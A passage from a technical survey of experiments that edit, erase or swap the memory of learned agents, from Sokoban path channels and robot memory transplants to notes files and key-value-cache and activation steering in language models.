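In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues identified 59 of the network's 96 hidden-state channels as path channels, most of them tied to one direction of movement. In a path channel for boxes, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. The network's filters extend these values from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An edited square therefore receives signals from unedited neighbours that still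 hold the old route.

They also tried writing most of a route into the network's hidden state. In one level, a box can reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both paths into the starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each, and let the network run. It completed both paths, kept the longer one and erased the shorter one. When they left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

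In this case, the network kept a poor plan after a single edit, even though a better one was also in its memory. This supports the idea that plans fail to last after release because the edit covers too few squares. The two experiments used different levels and edits, so the comparison is imperfect.

The network might also drop a poor plan by comparing it with a better one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for activations that give the value of each candidate plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. In the later paper's account, the strength of the activations serves as a value. Activations for different directions at the same square suppress each other, so the strongest one wins. Where a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and weaken it.

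The researchers tested both parts of this mechanism. When they removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. To test the spread of negative values, they found cases in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in channels for near moves.

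Of the two written paths, the one that reached its target with the stronger signal won, even though it was longer, so this competition does not compare the lengths of finished plans. The network usually takes short routes because they normally connect sooner. After release, a better plan could therefore win because it is quicker to complete, without the network measuring its quality.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. At the moment of release, a researcher could erase the old plan and write the poor plan along its entire route. If the network keeps the poor plan, the old plan on unedited squares probably reversed the original edit. If the network still switches to the better plan, it must have built that plan from the board. The researcher could then repeat the test without the connections through which directions suppress each other. If the poor plan now stays active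 beside the better one, competition between plans normally removes it.

Another test is to stop applying the edit and replace the whole carried state with one computed from the current board alone. If the network forms the same plan as it does when the edit stops and the carried state is kept, it did not need the old plan. The test is informative only where the old plan differs from the one the network would form from the current board alone.

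### Channels that control the next move

After labelling the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited them directly instead of using probes. They tested each group on 10,000 steps from standard levels. As in the best-case score, an edit succeeded if it could make the agent take any alternative action.

| Channels edited | What the channels represent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
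| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | Future moves of boxes and the agent | 88.1% |
| Box movement | Future pushes | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | Future steps of the agent | 53.2% |

Agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude cases where it was.

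Channels that represent only the next move score highest. The network extracts that move from the path channels, and its final layers use it to choose the action. A one-step score therefore measures how strongly a channel controls the next action, not whether the channel stores a plan.

A one-step test can also miss stored information. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel after the earlier push. Changing the long-term channel could therefore alter a push many steps later without affecting the next move, and a one-step test would count that edit as a failure.

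### Removing only what the network carried over

The second section described a more direct test of storage, in which Taufeeque and colleagues removed older information from selected channels but left them able to work. In that section's notation, the memory at step t is normally

mₜ = g(oₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

For the selected channels, the researchers replaced these values with those from

g(oₜ₋₁, 0)

The researchers ran the network on the previous observation, starting from a blank memory, and copied the results into the selected channels. Those channels then held what the network could compute from that one observation, but nothing it had computed earlier. The other channels kept their normal values, which the network could use to restore some of the missing information during the next step.

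An ordinary ablation fixes a channel at zero or at its average value, which removes the channel's stored information and also stops it from responding to the current board. For example, fixing the channels that pass the next move to the final layers would stop the agent from playing properly even if the rest of the network held a perfect plan. This failure would not show that those channels store anything.

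Taufeeque and colleagues call their method a "single-step cache ablation" but do not say in their description how often they applied it. "Single-step" most likely refers to the one step of history that the replacement contains. They describe the method as removing long-term dependencies, so they probably repeated it at every step. After a single replacement, the channels would start accumulating information again at the next step. The large fall in performance also fits repeated replacement, since the network starts every level with a blank memory and usually forms a plan within a few steps, so it could probably recover from a single replacement.

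The second section reported that the number of medium-difficulty levels solved fell by 57.6% for the path channels and 10.5% for the other 37. These falls appear to be relative to the original solve rate, because the paper describes a network that solves nothing as having fallen by 100%. The unedited network solves about 77% of these levels. If the falls are relative, it still solves about 32% without the older contents of its path channels, about 69% without those of the other channels, and about 45% when the edit affects a random 37 path channels.

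The path channels still contained a plan based on one look at the board, so the loss measures the value of the network's planning before that look, not the value of having any plan. The smaller loss for the other channels does not prove that they store little, because the network may be able to rebuild their contents from the path channels, which kept their full history in that test.

The eight channels with the highest one-step scores are among those 37. Editing these eight changes the next move almost every time. However, the network performs almost as well when they carry no information over from earlier steps, because it extracts the next move from the path channels again at every step.

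## Replacing an agent's memory partway through a rollout

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers edited chosen squares or channels of a network's state. They can also replace an agent's whole memory. At step k, they overwrite the memory mₖ with either the blank memory the agent starts a run with or one it built up in a different run. The rollout then continues without further edits. The replacement doesn't change the world or the network's trained weights, so the agent receives the observation it would have received anyway but has a different record of the past.

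The researcher replaces the memory only once, but the network reads the replacement at step k, an updated version of it at step k + 1, and so on until new observations overwrite it. This experiment shows how long missing or false information in memory affects behaviour. Replacing the memory before every decision is a different experiment, because it erases whatever the agent stored at the previous decision. It shows how the agent performs when it can't use its memory to carry information from one decision to the next.

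### The memory of a finished journey

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023) trained agents with LSTM memory to walk to a given point in simulated houses without sight, hearing or touch. Each agent receives only the target's coordinates and its own position and heading, so it can detect a wall only when a step forward moves it less than usual. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the target in 95.1% of runs, with a path efficiency of 62.9% (a score that compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero).

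After the agent finished a journey, the researchers copied its final memory into a second blind agent and gave that agent the same journey from the beginning. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. It typically left out the first agent's backtracking and detours. If the memory had held only a list of moves, it should have repeated the detours. The transplant also helped the second agent travel from the target back to the start.

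The second agent has its own LSTM, so the transplant shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the first agent uses it in the same way. To test how the first agent uses its own memory, the researchers rebuilt that memory at every step from a blank state and the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the target, and its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, enough to cover an average of 89 metres of walking. Part of the loss at small k could come from disrupting a network trained with unlimited memory, as in the reset tests of the second section. To check this, the researchers trained other agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. Even with 256 observations, the largest limit the researchers could train, these agents did not perform as well as agents with unlimited memory.

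### A swap that survives rewriting

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, replaced an agent's memory in the middle of a task, whereas in the blind-agent transplant the new memory was in place before the second agent took its first step. Their agent is a transformer that keeps up to 32 recent steps in full, along with a short summary of everything earlier. Once it has stored 32 steps, it writes a new summary from those steps and the old summary, then clears the stored steps.

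In one task, the agent searches a dark room of 64 squares for a hidden key and then a hidden door. It makes many attempts in 500 steps, and the key and door stay in the same places throughout, so remembering them can save a lot of searching. Just before step 257, the researchers replaced the agent's memory summary with one from a run in a different room. On its next attempt, the agent went first to the key's location in that other room far more often than with its own summary or a blank one.

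After the swap, the agent also opened fewer doors for the rest of the task than it did when the researchers instead blanked its summary once at the same moment. This effect persisted even though the network rewrote its summary seven more times. Every attempt begins with the agent back at a starting position, so the effect must have carried over from one attempt to the next through the agent's memory rather than its location.

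The effect of the swap was less persistent in a card-counting task. The agent sees 104 cards from four categories and must report at every step how many cards of a given category have appeared so far. After a swap, its answers matched the donor's counts until the next memory rewrite, 32 cards later, and then moved partway back towards the true counts. This is surprising, because the early cards never reappear and the agent's only new evidence about them is whether its answers earn a reward. In the dark room, the false memory lasted better even though the agent could have disproved it by visiting the square and finding no key. How long a false memory lasts therefore depends on more than whether the agent can get evidence against it.

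Outdated memories cause a similar problem even when nobody edits them. When the room's layout changed every 500 steps, the agent opened a door in only 34% of the later layouts. A version trained without the summary opened one in 72% of them, although it could not afterwards remember where the door was. Wang and colleagues suggest that information from the previous layout can bias the search.

They also cleared the summary at every rewrite, so the agent had only its recent steps to work from. This removed the summary's benefit in all four tasks. In the card task and a long maze task, the agent did much worse than the version trained without a summary, so part of the drop came from disruption rather than lost information.

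### Replacing memory before every decision

*MemJev* compares several repeated edits on one robot system. A high-level model receives camera images, keeps a recurrent state and chooses the next subgoal, such as lifting a particular cup. A separate policy with no memory carries out the subgoal. The 16 test tasks fall into four groups: counting repeated actions, tracking hidden objects, recalling which object or place an earlier event involved, and imitating a demonstrated movement. In every condition below, the high-level model still receives the last eight camera frames. The figures are percentages of successful runs.

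| Change to the recurrent state | All | Counting | Hidden objects | Earlier events | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Clear it at every decision and rebuild it from eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Swap in another run's state before every decision | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Stop updating it once the robot starts to act | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
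| Leave out the opening demonstration | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| Train and test a model without it | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

The differences between task groups are more informative than the averages. Counting depends on what the robot has done since it started to act, and success on counting tasks collapsed when the state stopped updating from that point. Leaving out the demonstration did not lower success on these tasks, because they have none. Imitation showed the opposite pattern. A general disturbance of the network would probably not affect the groups so selectively.

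Swapping did less damage than clearing, mainly in the counting tasks. The swapped state came from the corresponding point in another run of the same task, so it probably often contained a suitable count. In the tasks about earlier events, the right answer differs from run to run, and a swapped state was hardly better than a cleared one. A swap therefore removes only the information that differs between the two runs, and its effect depends heavily on which run the new state comes from.

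Clearing the state lowered the score by 30.5 points, but a model trained without the state scored only 19.1 points below the full model. Disruption may again account for the other 11 points or so. Each edited condition was tested in a single pass through 800 test runs, though the differences are large. In the comparison between clearing the state and leaving it intact, 259 runs succeeded only with the intact state and 18 only with the cleared one.

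Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SReWAM*, tried single and repeated clearing on the same robot policy. Its memory consists of small networks whose weights change a little after each observation, so clearing it means returning those weights to their trained values. They ran the robot until the memory had updated four times, then started three rollouts from the same simulator state. One kept its memory, one had its memory cleared, and one was given the memory from another run of the same task. This corresponds to one row of the four-arm replay, in which the world state is the same and the memory differs.

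The robot succeeded in 78.28% of rollouts with its own memory, 77.33% with a blank one and 76.48% with another run's. The drops from the first figure are about nine and seventeen of the 971 starting points. Yu and colleagues call the test exploratory and did not establish that the differences are statistically significant. In a test with 10,030 runs per condition, resetting the memory after every observation lowered success from 78.90% to 77.93%.

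Clearing the memory once thus reduced success about as much as clearing it constantly, but both effects are so small that the comparison means little. The same policy without any added memory succeeds in 77.1% of runs, so these tasks hardly require the robot to remember anything, and even a memory that works perfectly would appear unimportant.

### When the action changes but the choice does not

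Success rates also don't show whether a memory determined any particular decision. In the tray experiment from the second section, a robot has to return a block to the tray it came from. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping the memory always changed the robot's action but did not reliably lead it to the right tray.

Each action scored +1 if it moved the block towards the tray indicated by the agent's memory, −1 if it moved the block towards the other tray, and 0 if the direction was unclear. The average score is therefore the share of correct actions minus the share of wrong ones. It was 0.529, with 72.9% correct, about 7% unclear and 20% wrong. A policy that ignored its memory would choose the same tray for both histories, so it would be right for one and wrong for the other, scoring 0 with 50% correct.

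The figure given earlier, 20 fully correct pairs out of 64, understates how often the robot chose correctly, because each pair requires six correct decisions (two memories with three random seeds each). If errors were independent, a policy that was right 72.9% of the time would get all six right in about 15% of pairs, or ten of the 64. The errors were instead concentrated at one of the four target positions, where the robot chose correctly 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% at the other three. The robot seems to follow its memory well to most positions and badly to one, but the researchers can't say why because they did not vary the position experimentally.

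A second task, Swap, separated action from choice more clearly. The robot exchanges two identical blocks among three trays, moving one block at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested the moment when it has lifted a block and must choose an empty tray. They again built pairs of histories that end in the same scene but call for different trays. In all 24 pairs, the two memories produced different actions, but the robot headed for the same tray with both.

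The memory altered the movement slightly more in Swap, where it never altered the choice, than in the first task. On the researchers' scale, the average difference between the two actions was 0.059 in Swap and 0.054 in the first task. Ranking the tasks by this difference alone would therefore give the wrong order for how much the memory affected the choice.

When the researchers erased the robot's memory during ordinary Swap runs, most runs failed, so the robot does not ignore its memory throughout the task. It may use its memory at other moments, or the artificial histories may differ from anything it meets in practice. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce those 24 pairs exactly in ordinary runs.

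Irrelevant differences between histories could also change a robot's choice. To check this in the first task, the researchers had the robot reach the same situation by two different detours. It chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one and 75.7% after the other. This rules out a large effect of those two detours, though not of other irrelevant events.

### Following the robot to the end

The tests above stop after one short sequence of commands. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the memory once during ordinary runs of the tray task and let the robot continue. The donor memory came from a run in which the block belonged on a different tray. As a control, they rebuilt the robot's own history and put it back the same way.

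The policies Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++ each ran 48 continuations with their own history restored and 48 with the donor's history. With its own history, BridgeVLA++ completed the task all 48 times and Mem-0 47 times. With the donor's history, neither policy ever completed it. The robot settled on the donor's tray in all 96 of those continuations, so the failures were not due to confusion.

This result is convincing because of where the robot goes. A broken memory and a false memory both reduce success to zero, but only a false memory should lead the robot consistently to one particular wrong tray. In a separate set of Mem-0 runs, the researchers compared swapping the memory with erasing it. The robot's first sustained movement was towards the donor's tray more often after a swap than after an erasure, by 58 percentage points when they intervened early in the run and 67 when they intervened late.

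There are fewer independent tests than continuations, because the 48 Mem-0 continuations come from 12 pairs of runs and the 48 BridgeVLA++ continuations come from 24. If the true rate of redirection were only 78%, redirection would still succeed in all 12 independent pairs about one time in twenty. The result therefore establishes a strong effect on these policies in this task, but it does not establish that redirection always works.

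Whether a swap appeared to affect the choice depended on when the choice was measured as well as when the swap was made. After an early swap, the robot's next commands never pointed clearly to either tray, but all 24 continuations later reached a decision that matched the memory. Measuring only the next commands would therefore have shown no effect on the choice. After a late swap, the next commands already pointed to the matching tray in 21 of 24 cases. BridgeVLA++ showed the same contrast between tests. In the constructed situation, its actions changed with the memory but never clearly favoured a tray, while in ordinary runs a swap redirected it every time.

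The later commitment occurs because the swapped history stays in memory, so the policy reads it again at each decision, including the one that settles the destination. Replacing memory once can therefore act more like a constant activation edit than a single one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real two-armed robot, with eight pairs of histories and 32 runs per task. The robot returned the block in only nine runs, and in five of those it used the wrong tray. Changing the random seed altered its joint angles about nine times as much as swapping its memory did. With so much variation from other sources, the trial can hardly show whether memory guided the choice of tray.

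### Putting the memory back

If erasing a memory causes failure, restoring its contents should prevent the failure. Zhang and colleagues erased Mem-0's memory midway through Swap runs, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, then restored part or all of the memory. The memory holds 31 entries of equal size: the 30 most recent observations and one older record called the anchor.

| Treatment | Successful runs out of 36 |
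|---|---|
| No erasure | 26 |
| Erasure only | 6 |
| Erasure, then restoration of the anchor | 20 |
| Erasure, then restoration of everything | 20 |

Restoring the anchor alone worked as well as restoring everything because, by the time of the restoration, this 4,096-byte entry was the only difference between the damaged memory and the rebuilt one. The robot had already refilled the 30 recent entries with new observations, and a full restoration would have supplied the same entries. It had also stored a new anchor, but from observations made after the erasure.

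Because of the anchor, a single erasure can permanently damage a memory that soon fills up again. The robot can easily replace recent observations, but it can't go back and observe the start of the task. Checking whether the memory is full again would not reveal the loss.

Restoring the anchor turned 15 failures into successes and one success into a failure, a gain of 38.9 percentage points. With only 36 runs, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from 27.8 to 50.0 points. Neither kind of restoration brought the number of successes back to 26. The robot had been acting without the right anchor for up to 90 commands and may have misplaced blocks, and restoring its memory can't undo those mistakes.

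### Sensitivity to memory without use of the fact

The tray experiment could identify the donor's influence because the donor's memory specified a destination, but many studies record only whether the robot succeeds. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Success Rate* how little we can sometimes infer from a change in success. They tested robot policies that combine vision, language and action on a task that requires remembering a colour. Each test had two attempts, and the researchers edited the memory once, at the start of the second attempt.

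They tested four edits. The first repeated the original run exactly. The second changed the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. The third replaced records with others containing the same colour, and the fourth replaced them with records containing a different colour. If the robot relied on the remembered colour, the fourth edit should have changed many more outcomes than the third.

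| Edit | Outcomes that changed, out of 388 pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0% |
| Smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
| Different record, same colour | 13.1% |
| Different record, different colour | 14.2% |

Changing the colour added only an estimated 1.0 percentage point to the effect of changing the record, averaged over the two versions of the task, with a 90% interval from about −2.3 to 4.4. Most of the sensitivity appeared even when the stored information was practically the same. In a long rollout, a tiny difference in one movement can grow until the robot misses an object it would otherwise have touched. The procedure for installing edited records may also contribute, because the exact repeats did not go through it.

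Most of these changes cancel out in the overall success rate. Let b be the number of successes that an edit turns into failures, c the number of failures it turns into successes, and n the number of pairs. The edit changes (b + c)/n of the outcomes but lowers the success rate by only (b − c)/n. In the three-colour version of the task, the different-colour edit changed 31 of 193 outcomes (16%), 19 for the worse and 12 for the better, so the success rate fell by only 3.6 points.

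The study doesn't show that the robot lacks a usable memory of the colour. The second attempt displays the colour again, so the robot doesn't need to remember it. The robot's success rates, 34.0% with three colours and 23.5% with five, are close to random guessing, so a correct memory could explain little of its success. Some edits also failed to reach the policy, because in 17 to 30% of cases at least one decision retrieved no intact replacement record.

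Luo and colleagues also built a test that requires memory. The robot learns which drawer holds an object, goes through unrelated episodes and then has to choose between closed drawers that look the same. With memory, the system chose correctly in all 202 cases, compared with 53.0% without it, and success at the physical task rose from 39.1% to 74.3%. In a separate test of 401 cases, none of its decisions changed when the memory was altered slightly or replaced with one containing the same fact, and all of them changed when the replacement contained a different fact, as expected if the system uses the stored fact. However, the researchers prepared the records and used a simple scripted rule to read them, so the result supports the validity of the test more than any claim about learned memory.

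These findings are compatible with the tray task result, in which the robots were redirected. In that task, the robot could not get the answer from its current view, both policies could do the task, and the researchers scored where the robot went as well as whether it succeeded. The colour task met none of these conditions. In either task, an edit that changed outcomes in about 12% of rollouts would be weak evidence that the agent uses a particular fact, unless control edits that preserve the fact had a smaller effect.

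### Memory in files

A language-model agent can also store information by writing notes to disk. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained a model with four billion parameters to do this in shopping, programming, research and machine-learning tasks. The tasks take many turns, and the system clears the transcript when it grows too long or when a shopping session ends. The agent then has to continue from what it saved in its files.

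The researchers copied runs immediately after the first such clearing and continued the copies with the agent's notes kept, blanked, or replaced with notes of similar length from another task of the same kind. Blanking the notes lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them lowered it by 11.5. The largest drop, 29.4 points, came from blanking the notes in shopping tasks, where the agent makes a series of purchases that depend on one another and loses the transcript between them.

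All other files stayed the same, so in a programming task, an agent that had lost its notes could still inspect a half-finished repair to see what it had done. The drops in success therefore measure how much the notes help beyond the evidence left in the workspace.

A notes file serves as a memory because the agent writes it for its own later use and it survives when the transcript does not. But the file is outside the network. The agent has to run a command to read it, the contents come back as an observation, and another program could alter them without changing anything inside the agent. In the notation of the second section, the file is part of the world's state sₜ, not the memory mₜ. Swapping its contents therefore changes the environment, but has the effect of a memory swap.

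An agent whose notes file has been replaced can avoid the effect by leaving the file unread, noticing that the notes describe a different task, or checking a claim in them by running the program's tests. An agent whose hidden state has been replaced has no separate record to check, although it may still encounter evidence that contradicts the new state.

The notes' location also affects how an edit's effect is divided between memory and world. In a four-arm replay, the notes' influence counts toward the world's share if the researcher copies the files with the world, and toward memory's share if the researcher copies them with the agent. Either choice is acceptable, but the results mean little unless the researcher states which one applies.

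## Brief and constant edits in language-model agents

Everything a language-model agent writes, including any notes file, carries information forward outside the network. After an edit to the model's activations ends, its effect can persist through this text, the key-value cache and, if the agent has tools, files it has changed. Most experiments don't separate these routes, although it is fairly easy to separate the cache from the text.

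### What an edit leaves in the cache

For each new token, an attention head compares a query q with the keys of the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …), where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

The key and value of token j are both linear functions of its activations, kⱼ = W_K hⱼ and vⱼ = W_V hⱼ. If a researcher adds a vector r to hⱼ, the key changes by W_K r and the value by W_V r. The new key alters how much attention later tokens give to token j, and the new value alters what they receive from it. The changed key and value stay in the cache after the researcher stops adding r, so they continue to affect later tokens.

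The change also spreads to later tokens. When an unedited token attends to the altered entry, its activations change slightly, and so do the keys and values computed from them in the layers above. Deleting the edited token's entry would therefore not restore the cache, because later tokens' entries would still reflect some of the edit.

As with other kinds of memory, how much of an edit the cache carries forward depends on the layer edited. Editing a token's activations halfway up the network leaves its keys and values in the lower layers unchanged, and an edit above the last attention layer doesn't change the cache at all.

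### Separating the cache from the text

A researcher can remove the cache's contribution by stopping the edit, deleting the cache, and running the unedited model over the whole transcript. Any remaining effect must come from the words in the transcript or from changes to the environment.

The researcher can also do the reverse and keep the edited cache without the edited text. This means taking the transcript of an unedited run and feeding it through the model with the edit on, ignoring the tokens that the model would have chosen. Together with the two ordinary runs, this gives the four arms of the replay in the second section:

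| | Cache computed without the edit | Cache computed with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the unedited run | Ordinary unedited run | Unedited text, fed through the edited model |
| Text of the edited run | Edited text, re-encoded without the edit | Ordinary edited run, after release |

All four arms then continue with the edit off. If the agent uses tools, the researcher also has to restore the files and the rest of the environment that belong to each transcript.

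In this version, each cache covers the same text as the transcript paired with it. This avoids the main weakness of the replay, in which the agent's memory could record one move while the environment had carried out another. The combinations are still somewhat artificial, since the edited model has to process a reply it might never have written.

The researcher should also re-encode the unedited run as a control. Processing a transcript in one pass can round numbers differently from processing it token by token, and even a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses.

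In an agent with many turns, the software that runs the model may determine how an edit affects later turns without the researcher noticing. If a researcher edits only the third of ten turns, "an edit at turn three" could describe three different experiments. If the software keeps the cache, later turns attend to keys and values computed from edited activations. If it re-encodes the transcript with the edit off, the edit affects later turns only through the transcript's text. If it re-encodes with the edit still on, the edit may reach every token in the transcript, including user messages and tool results from before the third turn.

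If the edit has been on at every token from the start, re-encoding with the edit on removes nothing, because the new cache matches the old one apart from rounding.

### One token or every token

*One Token Can Be Enough* compares short edits with constant ones in four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B). The edit starts at the last token of the prompt and covers one token, five tokens or the whole response. Three of the five tasks concern refusing harmful requests, sentiment and politeness. In the other two, the model solves a maths problem and must give the final answer either in a box or in plain text.

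Edits lasting one or five tokens often gave much of the control of a constant edit and reduced the model's accuracy on general questions or maths less. In OLMo 3 7B, longer edits made the model refuse harmful requests slightly more often but reduced its accuracy more. A constant edit gave stronger control in some cases. Edits that faded gradually, or whose strength adjusted automatically, did not consistently beat the short ones on both control and accuracy.

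In the test of duration on OLMo 3 7B, the researchers chose the edit strength separately for each duration. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and chose the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's accuracy. That is a sensible way to choose a method, but it doesn't show that editing one token has as much effect as editing many tokens at the same strength.

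The paper also derives how much stronger a single edit has to be. Suppose a researcher adds λr to a set of tokens and wants the same effect on a later token's attention output by adding βr to just one of them, token j. If the edit changes only the values and leaves the attention weights alone, the two match exactly when

β = λ × (total attention on the edited tokens) / (attention on token j)

For example, suppose an edit of strength 0.1 covers 128 tokens that together receive 64% of a later token's attention, and the first of them receives 4%. Editing only the first token would require a strength of 0.1 × 0.64/0.04 = 1.6 to match. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one given by this formula came closest to matching a 128-token edit, although real edits also change the keys. No single strength matches the longer edit for every later token, because each distributes its attention differently.

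Both routes could be at work in one of the paper's examples. The researchers edited only the last token of a prompt asking how to make a dangerous drug. The model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further edits. Either the altered cache entry or the word "Sorry" could have sustained the refusal. A researcher could test this by giving the unedited model the same prompt with "Sorry" already written as the start of its reply. If it refuses as often as the edited model, the word alone is enough to sustain the refusal.

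The format of the final answer is a harder case because a long stretch of reasoning separates it from the edit. After the model finishes reasoning, a researcher could re-encode the prompt and the reasoning without the edit, then let the model answer. If the model still used the requested format, something in the reasoning, such as how it wrote intermediate results, must have carried the effect.

### Writing into the cache directly

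*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* describes a one-time edit to the key-value cache, meant to make small models reason before they answer. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference in last-token keys and values between prompts whose worked examples included reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only answers. After the model has read a new question, the method adds each layer's averages to the cached keys and values of one token in that layer.

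The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The constant edit adds a vector to the activations at every generated token.

| Model | ARC, no edit | ARC, constant edit | ARC, one cache edit | GSM8K, no edit | GSM8K, constant edit | GSM8K, one cache edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 24.3 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
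| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.7 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 39.5 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.6 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.5 |

On the science questions, the single cache edit scored higher than the unedited model in all six cases and higher than the constant edit in five. On the arithmetic problems it made little difference, and the largest gain came from the constant edit in Qwen2-0.5B. In these runs, the model always chose its most probable token. When the researchers sampled tokens at random instead, the cache edit lowered Qwen2-0.5B's score on the science questions from 38.1 to 36.0.

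The paper argues that the cache edit is more stable because its effects don't compound. A constant edit acts at every token on activations that already reflect earlier edits, whereas the cached entries for the prompt stay fixed once the model has read it. The researcher edits the cache only once, but the model can use the altered entry throughout the response, as the robots in the previous section did with a swapped memory. The entries the model later adds to the cache also reflect the edit.

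Re-encoding the conversation between turns would remove a cache edit, but the edit's effect on what the model has already written would remain. The same would apply to *Memory Inception* (2026), which computes keys and values from a piece of text and inserts them into the cache instead of altering existing entries.

### Why the first token matters so much

A single edit at the start of a reply can greatly change a model's answers. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer questions directly, without explanation. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that differed between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They raised one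 to ten of the features they identified, at the first generated token only. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, first token edited | Prompt asking for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
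| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

The edited models worked through the problem before answering. Llama-3.1-8B's average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 when the model was asked for steps.

Much of this effect probably comes through the generated text. In an example that He and colleagues examined, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first tokens were symbols and numbers such as "$" and "16" without the edit, and "Let" with it. A reply that begins with "Let" has to continue, most naturally with a calculation, whereas "16" is already nearly a complete reply. Starting the unedited model's reply with "Let" would show how much of the gain that one word accounts for.

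He and colleagues also moved the edit to later tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of editing one feature dropped sharply after the first token and soon almost disappeared, while the effect of editing ten features declined more gradually. They note that some direct answers end after about three tokens, so a later edit may come after the model has answered. The same pattern appears in the three-junction maze, where an edit has no effect once an earlier turn has determined the outcome.

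Early edits may also have an advantage because the researchers selected their features from activations at the first generated token, and those features may work best there. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could select features again at a later token and test them in replies that have not yet reached an answer.

In both Llama models, the edited feature normally peaks early in the reply and then quickly fades, so a single early edit is closer to the normal pattern than a constant one would be. But the feature does not seem necessary for reasoning. Over 200 problems, its highest value in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 when Llama-3.1-8B reasoned in steps and 0.01 when it answered directly. The standard deviation for the step-by-step replies was 0.41, four times the average, so the feature was probably inactive in most of them.

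He and colleagues tested whether reasoning depends on such features by suppressing 25 of them in Qwen3-4B at every token of the prompt and reply, while asking the model to reason in steps. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies were slightly longer than without the suppression. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%.

Editing one token was enough to start the reasoning, while the suppression covered every token. These results don't establish that reasoning is easier to start than to stop, because the researchers did not test suppression at a single token, and they raised only five features in this model but suppressed 25. Some of the loss under suppression may also reflect general damage from editing the model continuously. The suppression result shows that a model can keep writing at length while its reasoning fails, so a long reply is poor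 evidence that an edit has left the reasoning intact.

### The same number of edits on different tokens

The best time for an edit may depend on what the model is writing as well as how far it has got. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) fixed the steering vector, layer, strength and share of tokens to edit, and varied only the rule for choosing which tokens. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write less toxic, more fearful or sadder text.

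One rule chose which tokens to edit at random, and others chose them by how uncertain the model was about the next word. A third approach edited the tokens whose activations pointed least in the desired direction. When few edits were allowed, this approach changed the text two to three times as much as random or uncertainty-based choices did with the same number of edits. The difference shrank as more edits were allowed, because nearly every rule then edited nearly every token.

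Their most elaborate rule also takes recent tokens into account. At each token it measures the shortfall e, the distance between the activation's position along the desired direction and a target level. It also keeps a running average ē of the shortfall, and edits the token with probability p:

new ē = 0.8 × old ē + 0.2 × e

p = p₀ + e + 0.2 × new ē, limited to between 0 and 1

The researchers adjust p₀ until the rule uses the intended share of edits. An agent edited this way carries an additional state outside the network, the running average. Like any gated edit whose condition depends on the run, the rule is a dynamic strategy in the sense of the third section.

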